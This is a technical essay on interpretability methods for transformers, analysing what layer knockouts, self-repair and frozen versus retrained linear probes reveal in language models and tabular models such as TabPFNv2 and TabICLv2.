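ρ = (relative squared error after a layer) / (relative squared error before it)

where the relative squared error is the squared length of the error divided by the squared length of the activation vector. Layer 0 of GPT-2-small has a ρ of about 0.25, so it shrinks relative errors that enter from below. If the layer itself is damaged, the new error arises after this damping and later layers have to absorb it. This may help explain GPT-2-small, but it can't explain the general pattern. In LLaMA-2-7B, layer 0 has a ρ of 9.41, so it makes relative errors much larger, and removing it is catastrophic all the same.

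A third possibility is that an early layer creates a few extreme values, and removing it disrupts attention throughout the network. In many language models, some entries of the residual stream grow far larger than the rest, often at the first token, and many attention heads then put most of their weight on that token, called an attention sink. The extreme values carry almost no information about the particular text. Nepal and colleagues link the early-layer failures to "super weights", a tiny set of parameters that a model needs to produce fluent text. They found that removing only the MLP of an early layer caused complete failure, while removing only its attention did less damage. This result is consistent with the extreme-value explanation but doesn't test it directly.

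Sinks of this kind are a less natural explanation for Mitra. The model has no marker of row or column order, so it can't treat a row or column differently because it comes first. Its separate label slot could conceivably play a similar role.

The accounts differ in how much it should take to repair the network after a knockout:

| Explanation | Smallest repair that should work |
|---|---|
| The stream has the wrong overall scale | One rescaling factor |
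| Extreme values or other constant parts are missing | A fixed vector, the same for every input |
| Later layers need a different coordinate frame | One linear map, applied to each position separately |
| Information from other positions is missing | Only an operation that mixes positions |

A linear map with an offset can also restore scale and constants, so a researcher would have to try those simpler repairs first. The success of Zeng and colleagues' map shows that retrieval in Qwen3.5-9B does not need the early layers to mix positions, but not that the full map was necessary. If a rescaling or a fixed vector had worked equally well, "coordinate frame" would overstate what the early layers supplied.

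### When a single knockout misses a block

A small fall in performance can be misleading too. According to Biloš and colleagues, knocking out any one ICL block costs the classification version of TabICLv2 less than 3 pp. Zeroing the MLP of each of the twelve blocks in turn cost at most 2.0 pp on average, and making attention uniform in two neighbouring blocks cost at most 3.9 pp. Larger groups gave a different result:

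| Blocks with uniform attention | Mean accuracy | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.862 | – |
| First three | 0.810 | 5.2 pp |
| Last three | 0.804 | 5.8 pp |
| First six | 0.789 | 7.3 pp |
| Last six | 0.737 | 12.5 pp |
| All twelve | 0.572 | 29.0 pp |

For two groups of blocks A and B, the extra damage from removing them together is

I(A, B) = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

where D is the fall in accuracy. With the first six blocks as A and the last six as B, this gives 29.0 − 7.3 − 12.5 = 9.2 pp. Each half of the stack partly covers for the other. Someone who tested the blocks only one at a time might conclude that the whole ICL stack does very little, when in fact the model needs selective attention somewhere in it.

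Zeng and colleagues found a sharper example in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Zeroing the linear-attention steps of layers 12, 13 and 14 together cut retrieval accuracy to 0.13, whereas zeroing any one of them alone left it at 0.90 or higher. In the 1-billion-parameter Granite model, zeroing nine consecutive linear-attention layers together cut accuracy to 0.00, though it stayed at or above 0.73 when only one was zeroed.

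In the larger Qwen3.5-9B, even removing the whole group can leave accuracy unchanged. Layers 16 to 18 come just before layer 19, an ordinary attention layer that looks up the requested value. With the linear attention of layers 16 to 18 zeroed, the model still got every answer right in the main prompt format. But the share of layer 19's attention that went to the correct pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06, and the model's preference for the right value over an alternative halved. Later ordinary attention layers recovered the answer.

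A transplant experiment suggested the opposite about the same three layers. Zeng and colleagues took the layers' output at the final position from a prompt about one key and inserted it into a prompt about another. The model then gave the first key's value in 99% of cases. Transplants from any other group of linear-attention layers had no effect. A claim about location needs this kind of evidence, which shows that the output of the three layers determines which pair the model looks up, even though the model can usually find the right pair without them.

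How much a model depends on these layers varies with size, though not steadily. Averaged over prompt formats, accuracy after removal was 0.06 in the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, 0.41 at 2 billion and above 0.90 at 4 and 9 billion. In the two largest models, several groups share the role. Removing all of these groups left accuracy at 1.00 in the 27-billion-parameter model but cut it to 0.34 in a 35-billion-parameter model that uses only part of its network for each token.

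### Self-repair

Later parts of a network sometimes change what they do in response to a knockout, which researchers call self-repair. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) credit McGrath and colleagues with describing this in 2023 as the "Hydra effect". Their own main experiments are on single attention heads in GPT-2-small, so they show that self-repair exists but not how common it is for whole blocks.

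The task, which Li and Janson also used, is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the correct name, here Mary. Three heads normally contribute much of the signal for the correct name. Removing all three reduced the difference between the two names' pre-softmax scores only from 2.57 to 2.29. After the removal, eight backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

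An ordinary knockout can miss a backup. Suppose a main head writes p = 1, a backup head writes 1 − p, and the network needs the total to be 1. In the intact network the backup looks exactly like a useless head that always writes 0, and removing it changes nothing. Removing the main head sets p to 0, but the backup then writes 1, so the total stays at 1. Only removing both heads brings the total to 0.

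Gong and colleagues therefore score each head by how much its importance grows once the main heads are gone:

growth = (effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact network)

Ranking heads this way separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact network scored 0.665.

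Extra damage from a joint knockout does not prove that one part was compensating for another, because each removal also moves the network further from the conditions it was trained under. In LLaMA-2-7B, removing eight layers that each raise perplexity by less than 0.5 when removed alone would bring it to at most about 11.0 if their effects simply compounded. The best set of eight that Basu and colleagues list gives 11.61. Wietrzykowski's joint test is even harder to interpret. He zeroed the nine layers of SmolLM2-135M that he had labelled redundant, and perplexity rose above 15 million, but the nine apparently include layers 0 and 29, which he had probably never tested properly.

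Gong and colleagues used two controls for this problem. First, they found 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, changed the output by a similar amount and affected similar depths. When they used those sets in place of the main heads, the method's score for finding the backups dropped to 0.40, so general disruption does not explain the original result. Second, they removed the main heads while holding the backups' outputs at their values from the intact run. This lowered the model's preference for the right name by a further 0.57, which is direct evidence that the backups' response had been hiding part of the damage.

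The same test would help with TabICLv2. A researcher could knock out one ICL block, hold the outputs of all later blocks at their intact values, and measure accuracy again. If accuracy fell by much more than 3 pp, the later blocks had been compensating. If it fell only a little, the block's direct contribution was either minor or already supplied by other blocks.

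## Frozen and retrained probes: definitions and the patterns they produce

Even a well-controlled knockout measures only the network's output, so it cannot show whether the altered activations still contain the label. Probes at an intermediate layer can partly show this.

### The three accuracies

The comparison needs a family of classifiers, a reading layer, and separate sets of examples for fitting and scoring the probes. The family V is the set of classifiers a probe may use, here all linear classifiers. The reading layer r is the point in the residual stream where the researcher collects activations. These activations are written h(r) for the intact network and h̄(r) for the same examples under the knockout.

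| Accuracy | Probe fitted on | Probe scored on |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, C | Clean activations | Clean activations |
| Frozen, F | Clean activations | Altered activations |
| Retrained, R | Altered activations | Altered activations |

C and F come from the same classifier weights, and anything else estimated from the clean data has to stay frozen too. For example, many probing pipelines subtract the average activation vector before fitting. If the researcher recomputes that average on the altered activations, the "frozen" probe partly adapts to the knockout, and F will be too high.

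The full procedure is:

1. Choose a label, a block, a way of switching it off and a reading layer after it. Split the examples into a fitting set and a scoring set.
2. Run the intact network, store h(r) for every example, and record the network's own accuracy on the task.
3. Fit a probe on the clean activations of the fitting set. Score it on the clean activations of the scoring set to get C, and save its weights.
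4. Run the network again on the same examples with the block switched off. Store h̄(r) and record the network's accuracy again.
5. Score the saved probe on the altered activations of the scoring set to get F.
6. Fit a new probe, with the same settings, on the altered activations of the fitting set. Score it on the altered activations of the scoring set to get R.
7. Compare C, F and R with the majority baseline, and compare the network's accuracy in steps 2 and 4.

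The network's own accuracy is needed because the frozen probe is only a stand-in for the downstream network, which is nonlinear and may use the activations differently. But a wrong answer from the network doesn't show that the information was missing, even from its output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a simple example. The label is 0 or 1, and the network always gives class 0 a score of 0. It gives class 1 a score of −2 when the label is 0 and −1 when the label is 1. The network therefore always answers "class 0", but you can still tell the label from the score for class 1.

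### Splitting the fall in accuracy

The frozen probe's fall in accuracy is C − F. Adding and subtracting R gives

C − F = (C − R) + (R − F)

The decodability loss, C − R, is the part of the drop that remains after refitting the probe, and the readout gap, R − F, is the part that refitting recovers.

Ravulapalli and Chadha measured the values needed for this calculation, although they compared stages of training instead of using a knockout. They fitted a probe on a 7-billion-parameter language model and followed the model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The probe initially scored 0.864. By the end of training, the frozen probe scored 0.714 and a refitted one scored 0.792. The total fall of 15.0 pp consists of a decodability loss of 7.2 pp and a readout gap of 7.8 pp. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against treating these two parts as information loss and rotation of the activations,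 and the examples below show why.

The split also holds for averages over many datasets, but very different results can produce the same average. A mean readout gap of 25 pp could come from a gap of 25 pp on every dataset, or from a gap of 50 pp on half the datasets and none on the rest.

### Why refitting should never hurt

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, define the accuracy available to a family of classifiers as the best that any member can achieve:

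A_V(Y | H) = sup over f in V of P(f(H) = Y)

Suppose the researcher has unlimited data and a fitting method that maximises accuracy. Then R equals A_V for the altered activations. The frozen probe is also a member of V, so its accuracy on those activations cannot exceed the best in the family:

F = P(frozen probe is right on H̄) ≤ A_V(Y | H̄) = R

The readout gap therefore cannot be negative under these conditions. V also contains the rule that ignores the activations and always picks the most common class, so R cannot fall below the majority baseline. F can fall below that baseline, even to zero.

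No similar guarantee holds for C and R, because they describe different activations. If a knockout removes something that was obscuring the label, R can exceed C, which makes the decodability loss negative.

Real probes don't meet either condition. A refitted probe may learn chance patterns in the fitting set when it has few examples. Biloš and colleagues report a mean clean-probe accuracy of 0.467 after block 8 of TabPFNv2, below the majority baseline of about 0.50, so their fits can't be close to ideal.

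Logistic regression also minimises log loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct class, instead of maximising accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a classifier can do well on one measure and badly on the other. With two equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the correct one a probability of 0.501 is right every time, but its log loss is almost the same as if it always gave each class 0.5. One remedy is to compare log losses as well as accuracies. With unlimited data and no penalty on large weights, the refitted probe has the lowest log loss in the family, so the frozen probe cannot beat it on that measure.

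### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the clean activations are (y, s), where s is noise, set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip. The clean probe predicts "positive" when the first coordinate is above 0, and is always right. The table shows how logistic-regression probes, fitted with unlimited data, perform after four changes to the activations. The last column gives the total information about y in the altered activations, which is at most one bit.

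| Change | Altered activations | F | R | Decodability loss | Readout gap | Information about y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (y, s) | 100% | 100% | 0 pp | 0 pp | 1 bit |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | (−s, y) | 50% | 100% | 0 pp | 50 pp | 1 bit |
| Shift by 3 | (y + 3, s) | 50% | 100% | 0 pp | 50 pp | 1 bit |
| Collapse of the first axis | (0, s) | 50% | 50% | 50 pp | 0 pp | 0 bits |
| Product encoding | (y·s, s) | 50% | 50% | 50 pp | 0 pp | 1 bit |

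After the rotation, the frozen probe bases its answer on −s, which is unrelated to the label. A refitted probe recovers the label from the second coordinate. A rotation by 180 degrees would give (−y, −s), and the frozen probe would be wrong every time. An F far below chance is therefore evidence that the label is still encoded.

The shift is like the earlier example of a block that adds only a constant. The frozen threshold of 0 is now too low, and refitting moves it to 3. Rotation and shift produce identical scores, so a readout gap cannot show whether the directions changed or only the offset did.

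After the collapse, the first coordinate is 0 for every example and the second is noise, so no rule can beat 50% accuracy.

The product encoding gives the same probe scores as the collapse, even though multiplying its two coordinates recovers y exactly. Each coordinate averages to zero for each label, and *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that when every class has the same average activation vector, no linear rule can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction, for any convex loss. For a convex loss, a rule's average loss over a class is at least the loss at its average score for that class. A linear rule's average score depends only on the average activation vector, which is the same for all classes, so always predicting that score does at least as well.

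This theorem covers log loss but not accuracy. A rule that answers "positive" only when the two coordinates add up to more than 1 gets three of the four possible points right (75%), whereas logistic regression assigns every point a probability of 0.5. With a fit that maximised accuracy, the 50 pp fall would split into a decodability loss of 25 pp and a readout gap of 25 pp. The split therefore depends on the fitting method as well as on the activations.

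A later block could easily compute the label from the product encoding, because the label equals |a + b| − 1, where a and b are the two coordinates, and an MLP with two hidden units can compute this. So the downstream network may still be able to use the label when both probes fail.

Labels can be hidden from linear probes in real activations too. Ravfogel and colleagues took vectors that the language model BERT produced for short biographies, and removed gender until linear probes beat the majority baseline by at most 2%. They then trained a classifier with several output classes so that its choice of class would reveal gender, and with four to eight classes it recovered almost all of the gender information. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found a related effect in four image models. They equalised the average vectors of people with and without a given attribute,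 yet a probe could still detect the attribute among people who shared a second attribute. The product encoding works the same way, because its first coordinate is y among examples with s = +1.

Researchers deliberately removed the linear signal in these cases, so these cases show what is possible, not how often a knockout does it. Raw inputs can also have this form. In xor_2d, one of the synthetic tables that Biloš and colleagues use, the label apparently depends on a combination of two features in much the same way.

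### A readout gap without a change of frame

A large readout gap can appear even when the information has not moved to a different coordinate frame. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the activations contain the label twice, as (y, y), and the fitted probe uses only the first copy. An intervention then erases that copy, leaving (0, y). The frozen probe fails, but a refitted one succeeds by reading the second copy, which is still in its original position. A rotation would also make the frozen probe fail and the refitted one succeed.

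The example depends on how the probe was fitted. A probe with a penalty on large weights, such as the one Biloš and colleagues use, would spread its weight equally over the two copies, and the frozen version would still work after one copy disappeared. If the copies were noisy and differed in strength, the probe would rely more on the stronger one and could fail if that copy disappeared.

Redundancy of this kind seems to be common. Jiang removed the probe's own direction from the activations of small sequence models, then fitted a new probe. In 58 of 60 combinations of model, task and random seed, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. On a task that involves tracking how deeply brackets are nested, the models lost close to a third of their accuracy after the removal, while the refitted probe lost none. Removing one direction is a much smaller intervention than removing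 a block, but the result shows that the network can fail while a refitted probe succeeds, without any change of frame.

Changing a network's weights can also make a frozen probe fail even though the information remains accessible. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that storing a language model's weights at lower precision mostly left frozen probes intact, whereas fine-tuning often made them unreliable. Realigning the activations, without any new labels, made the original probes work again in every case that needed repair, so a changed frame explains these failures much better than a lost copy does.

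### Reading directly after a skipped block

The choice of reading layer can make the retrained probe uninformative. Suppose the researcher skips the whole of block k and reads the residual stream immediately after it. By the definition of a skip,

h̄(k+1) = h(k)

This holds for every example. The retrained probe's fitting and scoring data are therefore exactly the data for a clean probe one layer earlier. If the settings, split and random seed are also the same, the two probes are identical. Writing the reading layer in brackets,

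R(k+1) = C(k)

and the decodability loss becomes C(k+1) − C(k), which is just the change in clean-probe accuracy from one layer to the next. Nobody needs to run a knockout to find it. The frozen score is also available from the intact network, by fitting a probe after block k and applying it to the activations before block k.

Probing directly after a skipped block could be misleading, as the clean probes of Biloš and colleagues show. In TabPFNv2, mean accuracy rises from 0.467 after block 8 to 0.780 after block 9. If all of block 9 were skipped, a retrained probe directly after it would have to score 0.467, a "decodability loss" of 31.3 pp. Mean accuracy falls from 0.522 after block 4 to 0.445 after block 5, so skipping block 5 would appear to improve decodability by 7.7 pp. Neither figure would measure how the rest of the network performs without the block.

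Similar identities hold for some other knockouts:

| Knockout of block k | Activations directly after it | What the retrained probe repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Whole block skipped | h(k) | The clean probe one layer earlier |
| Output replaced by a constant c | h(k) + c | The clean probe one layer earlier, if the penalty does not apply to the offset |
| MLP zeroed | h(k) + Attn(h(k)) | A clean probe between the attention step and the MLP |
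| Attention step zeroed | h(k) + MLP(h(k)) | Nothing in the intact network |

The entry for the zeroed MLP applies to the TabPFNv2 knockouts, except for any normalisation at the end of the block. In TabICLv2, the identity cannot extend across the compression step because the activations before and after it have different shapes.

The solution is to read further on. One block later, the altered activations are

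h̄(k+2) = h(k) + f_(k+1)(h(k))

In the intact network, block k+1 receives h(k+1), never h(k), so this state is new. A probe retrained on this state measures whether the label is still linearly recoverable after a later block has processed input that the block was not trained on. It makes sense to probe several later layers, including the one where the network's own answer forms. For TabPFNv2, Biloš and colleagues use the layer after block 9, where clean-probe accuracy jumps. To see how knocking out block 9 itself affects later blocks, they need to probe after block 10 or 11.

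Probing at a later layer, rather than just after the skipped block, makes the cause of a loss harder to identify. Information present just after the skip may disappear because a later block overwrites it, and missing information may return because a later attention step copies it from another position. Probing at several layers after the skip can show roughly where the information disappears or returns.

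Software can also shift the reading point without warning. Jiang describes Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, in which each block returns its own output and the previous running total separately. Someone who stores only the running total reads one block too early, and would find no change after knocking out that block because the altered and clean activations there are identical. In another common implementation, the last stored vector has already gone through the final normalisation, so it isn't comparable with the others. The identity R(k+1) = C(k) is a useful check, because if the two accuracies differ after a whole-block skip with the same settings, something is wrong with the code.

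### Information that a limited reader can use

In information theory, the standard measure of how much the activations H reveal about a label Y is Shannon's mutual information:

I(Y; H) = H(Y) − H(Y | H)

On the right, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, and H(Y | H) is the average uncertainty after seeing them. The measure allows any rule for recovering the label, however complicated.

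Processing can never increase this quantity, so I(Y; g(H)) ≤ I(Y; H) for any function g. If g is invertible, applying its inverse is also processing, so the inequality holds in the other direction too. The two sides are then equal, which means that an invertible map preserves all Shannon information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use this argument to show that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence, if different sentences never produce the same activations. In the two-dimensional example, the rotation, the shift and the product encoding are invertible, and only the collapse is not.

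Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this condition almost always holds for standard left-to-right language models. With random starting weights and ordinary training, the probability that two different prompts produce the same final activation vector is zero. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector. Their proof is for intact networks, but its reasoning appears to apply when one block is skipped, because the result is a shorter transformer whose weights still have a continuous distribution. The proof does not cover the tabular models, which take continuous inputs.

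Skipping a block cannot reduce the total Shannon information about any label in the activations directly after the skip. In the intact network, block k computes h(k+1) from h(k), so across all positions together, h(k+1) cannot contain more information about the label than h(k), which the skip leaves in place. However, a particular position can lack information that attention would have brought there, and the information can be in a form that is harder to use.

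If "Is the information still there?" refers to Shannon information, the answer will often be yes, whatever happened to the network's accuracy. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a more helpful measure, which depends on who is trying to use the information. Let V now be a family of predictors that output probabilities, and let f[h](y) be the probability that f gives to label y after seeing h. The remaining uncertainty for this family is

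H_V(Y | H) = inf over f in V of the average of −log f[H](Y)

and the usable information is

I_V(H → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | H)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss for predictors that ignore the activations. If V contains every possible predictor, this is the same as Shannon information. If V contains only logistic regressions, the product encoding has no usable information about y, although it has one bit of Shannon information.

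Unlike Shannon information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains everything in the original text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Much of what a block does may resemble decryption. When clean-probe accuracy in TabPFNv2 rises from 0.467 to 0.780 across block 9, the total information in the network has not grown, but much more of the label is available to a linear rule at each row.

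In these terms, F measures what one fixed rule can extract, and R measures what the best linear rule can extract. The best possible rule of any kind would have some accuracy B on the altered activations, and the decodability loss can be split again:

C − R = (C − B) + (B − R)

For the collapse, B is 50% and the entire 50 pp loss is in C − B, so the information is gone. For the product encoding, B is 100% and the entire loss is in B − R, because the information is present but linear rules can't extract it. Linear probes can't distinguish these cases because they don't measure B.

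Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complicated, because it gives the closest estimate of Shannon information. In theory, BERT's vector for a word in context contains at least as much information about the word's part of speech as a fixed vector for the word alone. But when Pimentel and colleagues used multilayer networks as probes, their estimates were lower for BERT in six of eleven languages. They attribute these impossible results to limited training data. So even a powerful probe partly measures how easy the information is to learn from the available examples.

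### What each pattern supports

With "high" meaning close to the clean accuracy and "low" meaning close to the majority baseline, there are four possible patterns:

| Frozen | Retrained | The most it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The original linear rule still recovers the label at this layer | Whether the network has lost something else it needs |
| Low | High | Some linear rule recovers the label, but the original rule does not | Whether the frame changed or one of several copies disappeared, and whether later blocks can use what remains |
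| Low | Low | The fitted linear probes do not recover the label | Whether the label is gone, present in a nonlinear form, or too hard to learn from the available data |
| High | Low | Something is wrong with the refitting, since the original rule still works | Everything about the knockout's effect beyond the fact that the label is still recoverable |

The table only makes sense if the clean accuracy is well above the majority baseline. Many results fall between high and low, and for those the sizes of the decodability loss and readout gap are more informative than the labels.

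The network's own accuracy can change how we interpret a frozen probe's failure. If the network stays accurate, its downstream part must be using the activations differently from the probe, so the probe is a poor stand-in for it. If the network also fails but a retrained probe succeeds, as Biloš and colleagues report for early knockouts in TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, a mismatch between the altered activations and the later blocks is a reasonable hypothesis. But the network and the frozen probe may have failed for different reasons. For instance, the network may have lost information about the other rows that the probe never needed because the researcher supplied the labels when fitting it.

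## The two probes applied to knocked-out tabular models

Biloš and colleagues used both kinds of probe after knockouts in two tabular models, TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2. They also knocked out blocks in Mitra, but fitted no probes to its altered activations. In TabICLv2, they scored the frozen and retrained probes on the same datasets at the same point in the network, so the two scores are directly comparable. In TabPFNv2, the results for the two probes come from different datasets and perhaps from different knockouts, so the comparison is much less reliable.

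### The experiments

Both experiments use 49 classification datasets: 42 from the OpenML repository, three that come with the scikit-learn library, and four synthetic ones. For the real datasets, the random split for each seed has 80% of the rows in the context and 20% as queries. Biloš and colleagues average over seeds within each dataset and then over datasets, so a table with 150 rows counts as much as one with 2,000.

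| | TabICLv2 | TabPFNv2, frozen probes | TabPFNv2, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 49 | 49 | 11, plus one rough figure for all 49 |
| Seeds | 5 | 10 | Not stated |
| Blocks knocked out | Each column-embedding block; ICL blocks 0, 5 and 11 | Blocks 0, 5 and 9 | The MLP of each of the 12 blocks |
| Reading points | ICL input and last ICL block | Input and seven later layers | Layer 9 |

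"Layer 9" here means the activations directly after block 9. For the frozen probes in TabPFNv2, the paper reports classification results for blocks 0 and 9 but unfortunately not for block 5. Knocking out block 5 does the second-most damage in the paper's block-by-block table.

Biloš and colleagues used logistic-regression probes that penalize large weights. To check whether the penalty affected their results, they refitted the clean TabPFNv2 probes on 45 datasets with five penalty strengths, the largest 10,000 times the smallest. Accuracy rose by 29 to 32 percentage points between layers 8 and 9 at every strength, so this jump does not depend on the penalty. They report no such check for altered activations.

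### Column-embedding knockouts in TabICLv2

The clearest result comes from knocking out ColEmb-2, the last column-embedding block, and probing the row vectors that enter the ICL blocks. The row transformer and the compression step come between the knocked-out block and these vectors, so the retrained probe's score doesn't just repeat the score of a clean probe from one layer earlier.

The knockout reduces the network's accuracy from 0.864 to 0.583. At the ICL input, the clean probe scores 0.812, the frozen probe 0.555 and the retrained probe 0.752. The frozen probe's fall splits into a decodability loss and a readout gap:

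0.812 − 0.555 = (0.812 − 0.752) + (0.752 − 0.555)

0.257 = 0.060 + 0.197

Refitting the probe therefore restores about three-quarters of the lost accuracy. The retrained probe's accuracy is also about 25 pp above the average majority baseline, so a linear rule can still recover much of the class information. Biloš and colleagues conclude that the information is still present after the knockout, but that the ICL blocks cannot read it in its new coordinate frame.

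The other two column-embedding blocks complicate this conclusion:

| Block knocked out | Network | Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Decodability loss | Readout gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.864 | 0.812 | 0.812 | – | – |
| ColEmb-0 | 0.836 | 0.583 | 0.787 | 2.5 pp | 20.4 pp |
| ColEmb-1 | 0.849 | 0.655 | 0.806 | 0.6 pp | 15.1 pp |
| ColEmb-2 | 0.583 | 0.555 | 0.752 | 6.0 pp | 19.7 pp |

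The readout gap is slightly larger for ColEmb-0 than for ColEmb-2, but knocking out ColEmb-0 lowers the network's accuracy by only 2.8 pp, a tenth of the drop for ColEmb-2. For ColEmb-1, the gap is 15.1 pp and the network loses 1.4 pp. Biloš and colleagues say these two blocks show the same pattern as ColEmb-2 "at much smaller magnitude", which is true of the network's accuracy but not of the readout gap.

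A frozen probe can therefore fail on activations that the downstream network reads well. After the ColEmb-0 knockout, the ICL blocks bring the activations most of the way back to their usual form, and a frozen probe at the last ICL block scores 0.827, compared with 0.859 in the intact network. If the readout gap reliably showed that later blocks cannot read their input, knocking out ColEmb-0 would have done about as much damage as knocking out ColEmb-2.

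The three blocks rank in the same order by decodability loss as by damage to the network. But there are only three blocks, and a decodability loss of 6.0 pp is far too small to explain a fall of 28.1 pp by itself.

### Comparing the network with a retrained probe

The network's own accuracy relative to the retrained probe separates the three blocks much better than the readout gap does:

| Block knocked out | Network accuracy minus retrained-probe accuracy |
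|---|---|
| None | +5.2 pp |
| ColEmb-0 | +4.9 pp |
| ColEmb-1 | +4.3 pp |
| ColEmb-2 | −16.9 pp |

In the intact model, the ICL blocks do somewhat better than logistic regression on the same input. Knocking out ColEmb-0 or ColEmb-1 barely changes this advantage, but without ColEmb-2, the network does far worse than logistic regression.

The comparison is informative because the probe and the ICL blocks perform nearly the same task. Both start from the row vectors at the ICL input, learn from the labelled context rows, and predict the labels of other rows. After the ColEmb-2 knockout, logistic regression does this much better than the 12 trained ICL blocks. This is good evidence that the ICL blocks fail to use class information available to them, but it doesn't show why. The activations might lack a constant that the ICL blocks rely on, the class information might lie in different directions,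 or the knockout might add disturbances that logistic regression learns to ignore and the ICL blocks do not.

All this assumes that Biloš and colleagues scored the probes on query rows. Their two descriptions of the scoring rows conflict, but their results suggest query rows. In a separate experiment, they fitted a linear classifier to the final TabICLv2 activations of the context rows and scored it on the query rows. It averaged 0.859 on the 49 datasets with five seeds, the same as the clean probe at that layer. If they had scored the probes on context rows, whose vectors contain the supplied labels, I would expect accuracy close to 1.

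### How the ICL blocks could read what a frozen probe cannot

A frozen probe applies one fixed rule to each row separately. The ICL blocks also have fixed weights, but they compare query rows with context rows. A knockout alters both kinds of row, and if it alters them in the same way, the comparison may still work.

Suppose each row's activation is a single number, 1 for positives and −1 for negatives, and a knockout adds 3 to every row. Positives are now at 4 and negatives at 2, so a frozen probe with a threshold of 0 classifies every row as positive. A classifier that assigns each query to the class with the nearest average would still be right every time, because it computes those averages from the altered context rows. If the activations were vectors, applying the same rotation to all of them would not harm this classifier either, since rotation preserves distances.

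TabICLv2 behaves somewhat like such a reader. When Biloš and colleagues assigned each query to the class with the nearest average in the final activations, accuracy was 0.854, within 1 percentage point of the network's own. Shared changes could therefore plausibly explain the ColEmb-0 and ColEmb-1 results, although the ICL blocks contain many other fixed operations, and some shared changes would still disrupt them. Alternatively, the network may rely on directions that the knockout leaves unchanged, while the frozen probe relies on directions that it changes.

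The same pattern appears in *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026), a separate study of six tabular models, including TabPFNv2. For each layer, the researchers trained a separate decoder, a small nonlinear network with the same design as the model's own output head. They trained the decoders on synthetic tables with the rest of the model fixed. They then skipped one layer at a time and applied the later decoders without retraining them, so the decoders acted as frozen probes.

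In TabPFNv2, skipping a middle or late layer often made the next decoder's predictions worse, but predictions from later decoders recovered. Balef and colleagues call this self-repair. Because they didn't refit any decoders after the skips, they cannot tell whether later layers replaced missing information or the information was there all along in a form the next decoder could not use. In either case, a frozen decoder's failure directly after the skip was a poor guide to the final prediction. When the first layer was skipped, however, later layers did not recover.

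### Frozen probes in TabPFNv2

In TabPFNv2, Biloš and colleagues fitted probes at eight points in the intact network and applied them after knocking out block 0 or block 9. These are the results for the input and the later layers:

| Reading point | Clean probe | Frozen, block 0 knocked out | Frozen, block 9 knocked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.394 | 0.394 | 0.394 |
| Layer 5 | 0.445 | 0.418 | 0.445 |
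| Layer 7 | 0.470 | 0.313 | 0.470 |
| Layer 9 | 0.780 | 0.404 | 0.451 |
| Layer 10 | 0.798 | 0.499 | 0.496 |
| Layer 11 | 0.602 | 0.321 | 0.515 |

Knocking out block 9 cannot change the earlier layers. The clean probe scores above the average majority baseline of about 0.50 at only three of the eight reading points, layers 9, 10 and 11, so a knockout has little to damage at the earlier ones.

At layer 9, the frozen probe falls by 37.6 pp without block 0 and by 32.9 pp without block 9. At layer 10, the two knockouts have almost identical effects. The frozen-probe results therefore give little reason to assign the blocks different roles.

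According to Biloš and colleagues, block 0 sets the coordinate frame that later blocks rely on, whereas block 9 organises the class information into a readable form. They argue that block 0 cannot simply have supplied the class information, because a retrained probe "still recovers labels at lower accuracy" without that block. This argument depends on how accurate the retrained probe is.

### Retrained probes in TabPFNv2

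They report that the retrained probe loses about 40 pp when block 0 is knocked out, apparently across all 49 datasets. Their table for 11 datasets shows a loss of 48.1 pp from a baseline of 0.907. For block 9, they give only the 11-dataset figure, a loss of 6.3 pp.

Subtracting 40 pp from the clean accuracy at layer 9 gives a retrained accuracy of about 0.38 for block 0, which is below the majority baseline and slightly below the frozen probe's 0.404. The decodability loss is then about 40 pp, and the readout gap is about −2 pp, effectively zero. The 11-dataset figure leads to the same conclusion, since it gives an accuracy of 0.426, no better than the majority baseline for those datasets, which I estimate at 0.43 to 0.46 from their usual class counts.

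For block 9, suppose the 6.3 pp loss also held for the full 49 datasets:

| Layer 9 | Block 0 knocked out | Block 9 knocked out |
|---|---|---|
| Clean probe | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| Frozen probe | 0.404 | 0.451 |
| Retrained probe, approximate | 0.38 | 0.717 |
| Decodability loss | 40 pp | 6 pp |
| Readout gap | −2 pp | 27 pp |

On these figures, block 9 has the large readout gap. Its knockout looks much like the ColEmb-2 knockout, in that refitting recovers most of the frozen probe's drop. Block 0 shows no sign of this pattern. By the criterion that Biloš and colleagues apply to ColEmb-2, they should have assigned the frame-setting role to block 9.

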